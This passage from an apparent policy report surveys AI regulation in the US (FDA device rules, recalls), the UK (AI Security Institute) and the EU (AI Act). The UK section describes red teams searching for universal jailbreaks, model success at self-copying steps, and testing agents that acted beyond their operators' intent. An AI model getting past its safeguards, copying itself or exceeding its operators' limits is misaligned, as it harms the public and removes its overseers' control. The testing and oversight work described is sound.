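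A plan has three parts. The first lists the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and distribute the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Suitable changes include better accuracy from more data, compatibility with new equipment, and better results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The intended use has to stay the same. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself automatically or adapts differently to each hospital, though it suggests firm limits on how far these updates can go.

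The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can ask a court to seize it or stop its sale. Congress also required a competitor that wants to show equivalence to compare its product with the predicate device as the FDA reviewed it, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise the agency might clear a new device because it resembled software that no official had examined.

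The company keeps the test results for each update in its own quality records rather than sending them to the FDA, and the agency does not intend to review the change again. If a company misjudges a result, an inspector may be the first outsider to notice. This resembles the way carmakers certify their own cars in the United States, except that the FDA has approved the test beforehand.

### An X-ray program that its maker retrains

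One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its maker wants to retrain it to find more of the misplaced tubes, and to extend its use to more types of X-ray machine. The FDA leaves the required figures open, but suppose the original program finds 85 per cent of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90 per cent.

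The protocol first has to explain where the new images will come from and how the company will determine whether a tube was misplaced. For instance, two radiologists might judge each image, with a third to settle disagreements. The company must keep the test images away from the people and software involved in training. The test images should also generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data, because a program may learn the peculiarities of the hospitals it was trained on.

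The number of test images matters too. Suppose the retrained program must find at least 90 per cent of misplaced tubes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate must lie entirely above the old rate of 85 per cent. If it finds 360 of 400, the interval runs from about 87 to 93 per cent, and it passes. If it finds 90 of 100, the rate is the same but the interval runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. The true rate could be no better than before, so the company can't release the update.

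The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a program that flagged every X-ray would find every misplaced tube but be useless for sorting the queue. The company has to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If it compared each version only with the previous one and accepted one extra percentage point of false alarms each time, ten updates could add ten points without any of them failing its test.

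| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The retrained program passes every test | Releases the update, revises the label and informs users |
| The retrained program misses its target | Records the failure and keeps the old version |
| The program performs equally well on a new X-ray machine | Adds the machine to the label |
| The company judges tube positions by a method that is not in the protocol | Applies to the FDA again before release |
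| The program learns to recognise a collapsed lung as well | Applies to the FDA again before release |

The last case needs a new application even if the program recognises collapsed lungs as accurately as misplaced tubes, because the FDA has not reviewed the test for collapsed lungs or what happens to a patient when the program misses one.

Such a plan answers part of Collingridge's dilemma, since it makes later corrections easier while the regulator still sets their limits. It helps less with problems nobody foresaw. The FDA asks companies how they will notice worse performance in particular groups of patients, but the maker of a mammography program would still have to think of women who have had breast surgery. Other countries may follow the American model. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an international forum of device regulators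 has posted its own guidance on change control plans.

### 1,614 devices and few trials

The FDA's public list of AI devices has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The agency last updated the list on 4 September 2026, and 76 per cent of the entries are in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list is incomplete because the agency finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, as it explains in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, and may miss a device if its maker described it in other words.

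Abulibdeh and colleagues identified 1,357 AI devices up to December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to a registered trial. Of those trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome, and only three mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Nine of the 34 trials had fewer than 100 participants, and companies sponsored 32 of them.

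The search probably missed some trials, because it relied on links in the FDA's own summaries and on automated searches for device names. Devices without a registered trial may also have been tested in other ways. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a publicly reported clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices it examined. A good accuracy study may be enough for a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber. But a program that tells a doctor which patient to see first also needs a study of what happens to patients, because only that would show whether doctors ignore its alarms or trust them too much.

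### Recalls

If clearance lets weak products through, some should later be recalled. Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall entries covering 60 of them (6.3 per cent). Faulty diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the entries. About 43 per cent of the entries came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

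The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also sell more units, which would give more people the chance to find a fault. The study relied on public summaries, had little follow-up for recent devices, and left out software fixes that companies didn't label as recalls.

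Ren and colleagues studied devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and found 43 recalled devices among the 903:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrinks when the analysis accounts for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, Ren and colleagues estimate a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year if it has a clinical study and 4.9 per cent if it has none. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 1 to 13 per cent and 2 to 17 per cent, overlap almost completely. Recall rates differed much more clearly between devices with and without hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone.

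The two studies draw on the same FDA list, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together they make it plausible, but far from certain, that better testing before clearance would prevent recalls. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A company that monitors its product closely will find more faults than one that doesn't, and a program that misses cancers at the rate its maker reported gives no cause for a recall. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring tests on new patients before clearance or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies further data. Temporary clearance looks more promising because hospitals would get the device early and the company would still have to produce the evidence.

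### Software outside the rules

Much medical software never goes through FDA review. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds from the legal definition of a device, including programs that give doctors recommendations and let them check the reasons for themselves. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for this exclusion. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for many low-risk software functions (Mondaq).

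In January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance on both decision support and wellness products. It had previously expected exempt decision support to offer doctors a list of options, but it now accepts a single recommendation where only one option makes medical sense, if the software meets the other conditions. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can also count as a wellness product if the company sells it for fitness and not for managing a disease. These changes spare companies some paperwork, but they rely on people using products as the label intends. A busy doctor may not check the reasons for a single recommendation, and someone with high blood pressure may well adjust their medication based on the wristband's readings.

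The original version of Epic's sepsis program had no FDA clearance when hospitals adopted it. The agency did not issue guidance treating sepsis warnings as a device function until 2022, after outsiders had published the program's poor results.

How to regulate programs that hospitals build for their own patients is also disputed. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for programs built in academic medical centres, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

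### Generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Whether it had authorised any generative AI depends on the definition. The Medical Futurist reports that it had not, but *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data among 1,016 authorisations. MedTech Dive reports that consumer tools are multiplying. A general chatbot does not become a medical device because people ask it about their symptoms, since the legal definition depends on what the maker intends it for.

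On 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for public advice on medical devices that use generative AI, in a discussion paper with 26 questions. It was the agency's first attempt at a comprehensive approach, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. By that standard, a program that explains a diagnosis to a patient would need less evidence than one that orders treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to exclude any software that the law does not define as a device.

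The other topics include monitoring after sale, software agents, and a competency-based way of evaluating devices before sale (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The FDA also raises the possibility of a master file, in which the developer of a general-purpose model would give the agency information about the model. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe (*Applied Clinical Trials*, 2026).

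A master file could help with a weakness of change control plans. The maker of the feeding-tube program decides when to retrain it, but a company that builds a device on another developer's language model doesn't control when or how that model changes, so it can hardly describe the changes in advance. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so testing one once on a fixed set of cases proves less than it does for an X-ray program.

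The paper sets no policy and leaves open whether its ideas would fit the FDA's current legal powers, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). But the FDA took five years and eight months to get from a discussion paper to final guidance on change control plans. At that pace, it would issue final guidance on generative AI in 2032.

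### Reviewers

The FDA's speed depends partly on its staff. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed recently hired employees from the device centre, including some who reviewed AI products, and asked some of them back within days. That spring the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it promised to spare reviewers. These totals don't show how many of the remaining staff can judge a machine-learning application. The FDA did not update its public list of AI devices from September 2024 to July 2025, but Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, saw no sign that the staff changes were the reason.

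### Approval for frontier models

Tutt's "FDA for algorithms" was an early version of the current argument that developers of frontier models should have to satisfy a public body that a model is safe before releasing it. Some current proposals would let federal officials block a release. One argument for requiring approval is that the developer, who holds most of the information, would have to show that the model is safe. Without an approval requirement, the government has to find the evidence of danger.

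The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has compared AI regulation with the FDA's work and finds them most alike in that regulators need a real threat to make companies comply. Drug companies produce expensive evidence because they can't market a drug without it. The largest AI companies can treat a fine as a routine business expense, but they could not do the same with a ban on release. The FDA can also bar people who falsify records from the industry and have products stopped at the border.

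The comparison is weaker on what to approve. A drug enters the market when a company starts to sell it, whereas a company may build an AI system and use it only internally, or adapt a model bought from someone else. AI Now points out that if the market includes every company that develops AI for its own use, then Walmart is an AI company. A rule that applied only at sale would miss models in internal testing, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. AI Now also doubts that the amount of computing used in training is a good way to select models for review, because risk depends heavily on where people use a system.

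The courts are another obstacle. In 2022 the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic importance, and in 2024 it ruled that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. AI Now concludes that a statute creating an AI regulator should expressly give it the power to interpret unclear terms.

AI Now also warns that an industry can gain influence over its regulator. It cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work, but the figure comes from an article on drug regulators and may not hold for devices. The agency negotiates these fees with industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spends the money and whether it meets its deadlines. The risk would probably be greater for a regulator of frontier models, because a handful of developers would pay nearly all the fees.

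A frontier model would be harder to test than the feeding-tube program, which has one purpose and a measurable error rate. Frontier models have no single intended use, and the harms that worry governments most are too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size. The FDA lets most AI devices onto the market because they resemble earlier ones, not on the basis of trials like those for new drugs, which advocates of approval usually have in mind. A frontier regulator with few staff and a new model to review every few months would be tempted to do the same, and might approve a model that looked much like the last one but had acquired a dangerous new ability.

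## The United Kingdom: existing regulators and the AI Security Institute

British governments have mostly left AI to existing regulators, as the White House recommended for the United States in 2016. Since 2023 the UK has also had an institute that tests frontier models before their developers release them. The institute has money and experts but no legal power to demand access to a model, and in autumn 2026 it lost access to new American models for 17 days. In 2024 the governing Labour party promised a law on the most powerful models, but it has not introduced one.

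### Two parliamentary reports

On 12 October 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. The committee thought it was too soon to set rules for the whole field, but wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social effects to begin at once. It asked for a standing commission on AI, including philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, to be set up at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It also wanted a council of academics and industry leaders to write a national strategy for robotics.

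In the November 2017 budget, the government announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation instead of creating the commission. The centre would advise ministers on much the same questions from inside a government department.

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which has 74 recommendations. The peers considered "blanket AI-specific regulation" inappropriate at that stage and thought existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. They warned that this could place a substantial extra burden on regulators, who would need the resources to handle it. They also asked the Law Commission, which reviews English law, to check whether the law dealt adequately with liability when an AI system causes harm. They proposed a code of five ethical principles for all sectors.

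The committee's most demanding recommendation was that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. If applied strictly, the recommendation would have ruled out much of the medical software now on sale.

Ministers agreed with the proposal on existing regulators, which didn't require them to do anything new. They never adopted the code or the rule about explanations, and they refused to change the military's unusually narrow definition of an autonomous weapon to match other countries' definitions.

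The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's useful work included a long review of bias in algorithms and a standard form, developed with another government team, on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The government said it would establish the centre in statute but never did, so ministers did not need a vote in Parliament for the changes that followed. The centre's independent advisory board ceased to exist in 2023, and in February 2024 the science department renamed what remained the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

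### Five principles without a statute

The government set out its general policy in March 2023, in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. (A white paper is a formal statement of policy, often a step towards legislation.) It asked existing regulators to apply five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust.
- People should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
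- AI should be fair, which includes obeying discrimination and consumer law.
- Someone should be accountable for each system.
- People should be able to contest a harmful decision and obtain redress.

The white paper created no new regulator or legal duty. It left each regulator to decide what the principles meant in its own field, so expectations for the same language model could differ between a bank and a school. A central team in government would watch for risks that crossed sectors and for gaps between regulators. This was an improvement on the 2016 White House report, which had no such team.

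Ministers expected to legislate when parliamentary time allowed to make regulators "have due regard" to the principles. The government has never introduced this duty, which would have required regulators to consider the principles when making decisions, without dictating the outcome or giving them new powers over companies.

### What the regulators did with the principles

In February 2024 the government asked more than a dozen regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It also offered them £10 million in total to help build expertise, or less than £1 million each if divided equally.

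Unlike most American agencies in 2021, the British regulators published plans, and many concluded that their existing rules covered much of what was needed. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of banks and insurers, cited its rules on good outcomes for customers and on the personal responsibility of senior managers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said that the five principles closely resembled principles it had enforced for years. The medicines regulator opened the AI Airlock, a scheme in which makers of medical AI test their products under the regulator's supervision. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could take on less new work because its annual budget had stayed at about £17 million since 2016.

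For example, if an employer buys a program to rank job applicants and it ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the equality commission can act under discrimination law. The ICO can act if the program misuses personal data. But no regulator is responsible for how employers recruit, so neither body routinely inspects such programs. In 2024 the ICO audited several suppliers of recruitment software with their consent. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed a candidate's sex or ethnicity from the name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the suppliers accepted all of them at least in part. The audits are good evidence that an existing regulator can find AI harms if it looks for them, though a supplier with worse software could have declined to take part.

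### Gaps and overlaps

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, published *Regulating AI in the UK*. It found that recruitment, education, policing and much of central government had either no dedicated regulator or only patchy supervision. The principles could have little effect in those areas because nobody was responsible for applying them.

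Parliamentary committees reached similar conclusions. In August 2023 the Commons science committee warned that the UK would fall behind the EU and the United States without a bill in the next session of Parliament. In February 2024 a Lords committee that had studied large language models found that ministers were too slow in giving regulators the tools they needed, and wanted some regulators to have stronger powers to investigate and punish. That May, the Commons committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient and asked the government to publish its analysis of gaps between regulators.

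In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. More than three-quarters of financial firms were using AI by then. The committee asked for stress tests based on AI failures and for guidance on who is responsible when an AI system harms a customer. Financial services should have been the easiest case for existing regulators, because the sector has rich firms, experienced regulators and plenty of law. The committee's criticism suggests that a regulator may have enough legal power and still be slow to use it.

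The same month, Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Ofcom could investigate the images on X under the Online Safety Act 2023, but not the making of such images in the separate Grok app, because the act did not cover every kind of chatbot. Ministers then promised to extend the law.

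Overlaps have caused less trouble. The regulators for communications, data protection, competition and financial conduct coordinate through a joint forum, which for a time ran a service that gave companies a single answer to questions involving several regulators. Such a service helps a company with a new product, but not a person who has lost a job or been refused a loan and doesn't know which regulator to ask.

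The government's own record on AI resembles that of the American agencies. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 per cent already used AI. In March 2025 the Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that the public register that uses the centre's standard form had only 33 entries by that January. The committee also found that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled.

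### From a taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The white paper proposed little for frontier models because no single regulator covers them. The government dealt with them separately, announcing a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 and appointing Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it in June. Hogarth later wrote that the department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI at that point. The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when the government held an international summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there that governments should help test their models before release.

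In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Those subjects stayed with the equality commission and other regulators, whose budgets did not grow to match.

The institute spends about £66 million a year, almost four times the equality commission's budget and several times that of CAISI, its American counterpart. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has recruited well despite paying less than AI companies. Its leaders also work close to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's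 *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security.

The institute had less trouble with money and expertise than almost any other body covered so far. It began with a small team and an agreement, which is much faster than waiting for a statute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries.

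### How the institute tests a model

The institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, free software that it wrote. An Inspect test has three parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them and which tools it may use, and a "scorer" that marks the results. In a simple cybersecurity test, the model gets access to an isolated computer network containing a hidden string of characters. It has to find a weakness, break in and report the string, and the scorer checks whether it is correct. Several other national institutes also use Inspect, which makes their results easier to compare.

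Other methods need more people. In "uplift" studies, the institute gives volunteers without specialist training a scientific task and lets some use an AI model while others have only the internet. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model would help an amateur. The institute also employs red teams to try to get past a model's safeguards. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes the model answer a wide range of harmful requests it should refuse.

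The institute brought together results from more than 30 models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks at the level of an apprentice | About 10% solved, early 2024 | 50% solved, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person about an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40% solved, 2025 |
| Steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | 5% success, 2023 | 60% success, 2025 |
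| Time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

In the uplift work, people without training were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus from its genetic material if they used AI. The jailbreak result was the most encouraging because it showed that developers can make misuse much harder. But the institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and a determined attacker could easily spend seven hours looking for one.

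Models' progress in hacking has sped up since the December report, which estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks they could complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubled about every eight months. An earlier statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), cites tests the institute published in May 2026, which put the doubling time since late 2024 at five months. At that rate, task length grows about 5.3-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold when it doubles every eight months. The newest models were well above even the five-month trend.

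One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the institute tested in April 2026 on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute noted that the simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

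### What the tests changed

The institute doesn't pass or fail models and can't stop a release. Its influence depends on what developers do with its findings, and some evidence suggests they use them. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them. Anthropic said the same month that one universal jailbreak had led it to redesign part of its safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts, but they admit that outsiders broke the safeguards, which is not obviously self-promotion. The public learns less than the developers do, because the trends report does not identify the models behind many of its results. Readers can't tell, for example, which developer's safeguards took ten minutes to break.

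Testing powerful agents is also risky for the tester. According to Narayan's September statement, the institute was one of the organisations whose agents acted in ways their operators had not intended over the summer. The institute had deliberately given its agent internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Narayan told Parliament that good existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the reported incidents. This suggests that the institute's own precautions fell short, although it exists partly to know what precautions are needed.

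### Seventeen days without access

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the institute access to their models before release. The Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developers that refused. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

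A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This reason has some merit, because a model that finds unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the British testers had been finding weaknesses in American models for two years, which benefited American companies. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

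British officials and ministers lobbied the companies and the US government, including at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

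Seventeen days is a short time, but developers now release models every few months, and testers who get access after a model's release can't help fix its safeguards before then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can't count on privileged access and should do more work that doesn't depend on it. They recommend that it help British testing companies meet a common standard, which the national accreditation body could then certify. They also recommend that it do more research on how to verify developers' claims and trace agents' actions.

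### The promised AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which lists a government's planned laws, repeated the aim more vaguely. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a planned bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make the institute independent of ministers. The government then repeatedly delayed the bill, partly because of a dispute about copyright and partly, according to press reports, to avoid a clash with the Trump administration. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced his own short bill to create an AI authority. The Lords passed the first version, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

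Parliament has legislated on narrower subjects, including self-driving cars. On frontier models, Narayan told the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacks the power stations and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. The argument also fails because developers train frontier models abroad and sell them in Britain. Getty Images lost the main claim in its copyright case against the image company Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took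 place in the UK.

The government has a better case for caution. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) recalls that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four. Narayan concludes that new laws are not enough without institutions that have the expertise to act. Voluntary cooperation can also give testers more access than a statute would. OpenAI, for example, let the institute use versions of its models with safeguards removed and read the private reasoning of its safety monitor. A company that complies only because it must would probably work through its lawyers and hand over the minimum. A statute written in 2023 might also have concentrated on chatbots and missed agents.

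The AI Security Institute has no legal right of access like the one Parliament gave factory inspectors in 1833, who could enter any mill. Its access depends on companies' promises, and critics of voluntary rules point out that companies are most likely to break these when keeping them is expensive. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted Narayan telling companies "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but he had no power to make them comply.

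A duty to provide access would have given Britain more bargaining power in the September dispute, because the government could then have made access a condition of selling the model in Britain. That threat works only if a developer values the British market more than the time it would lose. The duty would not have settled the dispute by itself, because the White House could have turned its request into an order, and a developer facing conflicting demands from two governments would probably obey its own.

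### A clause in the cyber bill

With no AI bill to amend, supporters of statutory powers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. At a committee sitting recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, Narayan opposed amendments on reporting AI risks. He said he shared the concern, but that the bill did not list specific risks for organisations to report.

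In spring 2026, after Anthropic revealed how many software weaknesses Mythos could find, MPs proposed a power to shut down AI systems that posed a serious risk, Computer Weekly reported. The explanatory statement in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) describes this as a "last-resort" power for the secretary of state, for emergencies such as cyberattacks by autonomous systems and AI that escapes human oversight. Peers took up the idea of an "AI kill switch" in September, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). Such a power would be hard to use against a model running in an American data centre, though ministers could perhaps cut off British access to it.

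By October the government had moved some way towards its critics' position. Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control and near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed regulations are to follow after consultation with industry.

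The amendment's reach is disputed. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the government has asked for much of what the AI bill was supposed to contain, but in a cybersecurity clause and with far less debate. The amendment's reach will depend largely on the regulations, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no legal power to compel a company to share a model.

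## The European Union: from expert reports to the AI Act

The European Union has had an AI law since 2024, while Britain has money and testers but no law on frontier models. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for high-risk ones, and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect and fine the developers of general-purpose models. Many of its ideas come from documents that EU bodies published between 2017 and 2020. Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later, after the Commission had proposed the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has enforced those rules more visibly than any other part of the Act. Sellers of hiring software and other high-risk systems have until December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than the Act first gave them.

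### The 2017 resolution on robotics

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robots, since only the Commission can propose EU laws. The Parliament wanted a European agency for robotics and AI to supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, much like Calo's commission in the United States. It also wanted a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance for them, a compensation fund, and a code of conduct for engineers.

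Most of the public argument was about one clause, which asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. They thought it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and would help manufacturers avoid responsibility. The Commission never proposed this legal status for robots.

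In 2024 the Commission partly carried out the proposal for an agency by setting up an AI Office, but the office is a section of one of the Commission's own departments and has no independent board or budget. The register became a public database of high-risk AI systems, which lists each product once rather than each machine. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm from AI in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A separate directive on defective products now treats software as a product, so software makers can owe compensation even if they were not careless. That directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

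### From guidelines to a proposal

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and campaign groups to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, had no legal force, but its seven requirements reappear in the Act with varying strength:

| Requirement of 2019 | What the Act made of it |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A person must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system |
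| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems need adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training and test data; older data protection law covers privacy |
| Transparency | Instructions and logs for high-risk systems; labels for chatbots and deepfakes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | A duty to look for bias in the data |
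| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes, though many developers of general-purpose models must record energy use |
| Accountability | Documentation, quality management, supervision and fines |

One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that under pressure from industry the group had given up its "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should permit. Some of them came back two years later as legal bans. Social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score, is now illegal. Autonomous weapons, another of Metzinger's red lines, are outside the Act because it does not cover military AI.

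The AI Act's risk-based approach came from the Commission's white paper of February 2020. Under the white paper, AI would count as high-risk if it was used in a risky sector, such as health or transport, and in a way that made significant harm likely. AI used in recruitment would always count as high-risk. The white paper also proposed a voluntary quality label for low-risk AI, which the Commission later dropped. In its legislative proposal of April 2021, the Commission replaced the two-part test with a list of uses. A list is cruder, but a company can look up whether its product is high-risk.

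A law passed as quickly as some people wanted in 2017 would have been about robots. The 2021 proposal was based on a list of uses, which had no obvious place for a model that can do almost anything, and it included no rules for such models. Member states began adding some in 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, and by June 2023 the Parliament wanted duties for the developers of all such models. France, Germany and Italy, worried about their own start-ups, argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 put light duties on all developers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on developers of the largest models.

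### Four classes of risk

| Class | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; inferring the emotions of employees or pupils; collecting faces from the internet to build a recognition database | Banned, with a few exceptions |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants; marking exams; scoring people's credit; AI that controls a safety function in a lift | Allowed if the system meets detailed requirements |
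| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to tell that it is AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; most video games | No new duties |

The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. The risk classes can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also identify itself as AI, and it is illegal if it judges applicants' emotions from their faces.

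### A hiring tool under the Act

If a company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, then under the Act the company is the provider and an employer who uses the program is the deployer. Each has separate duties.

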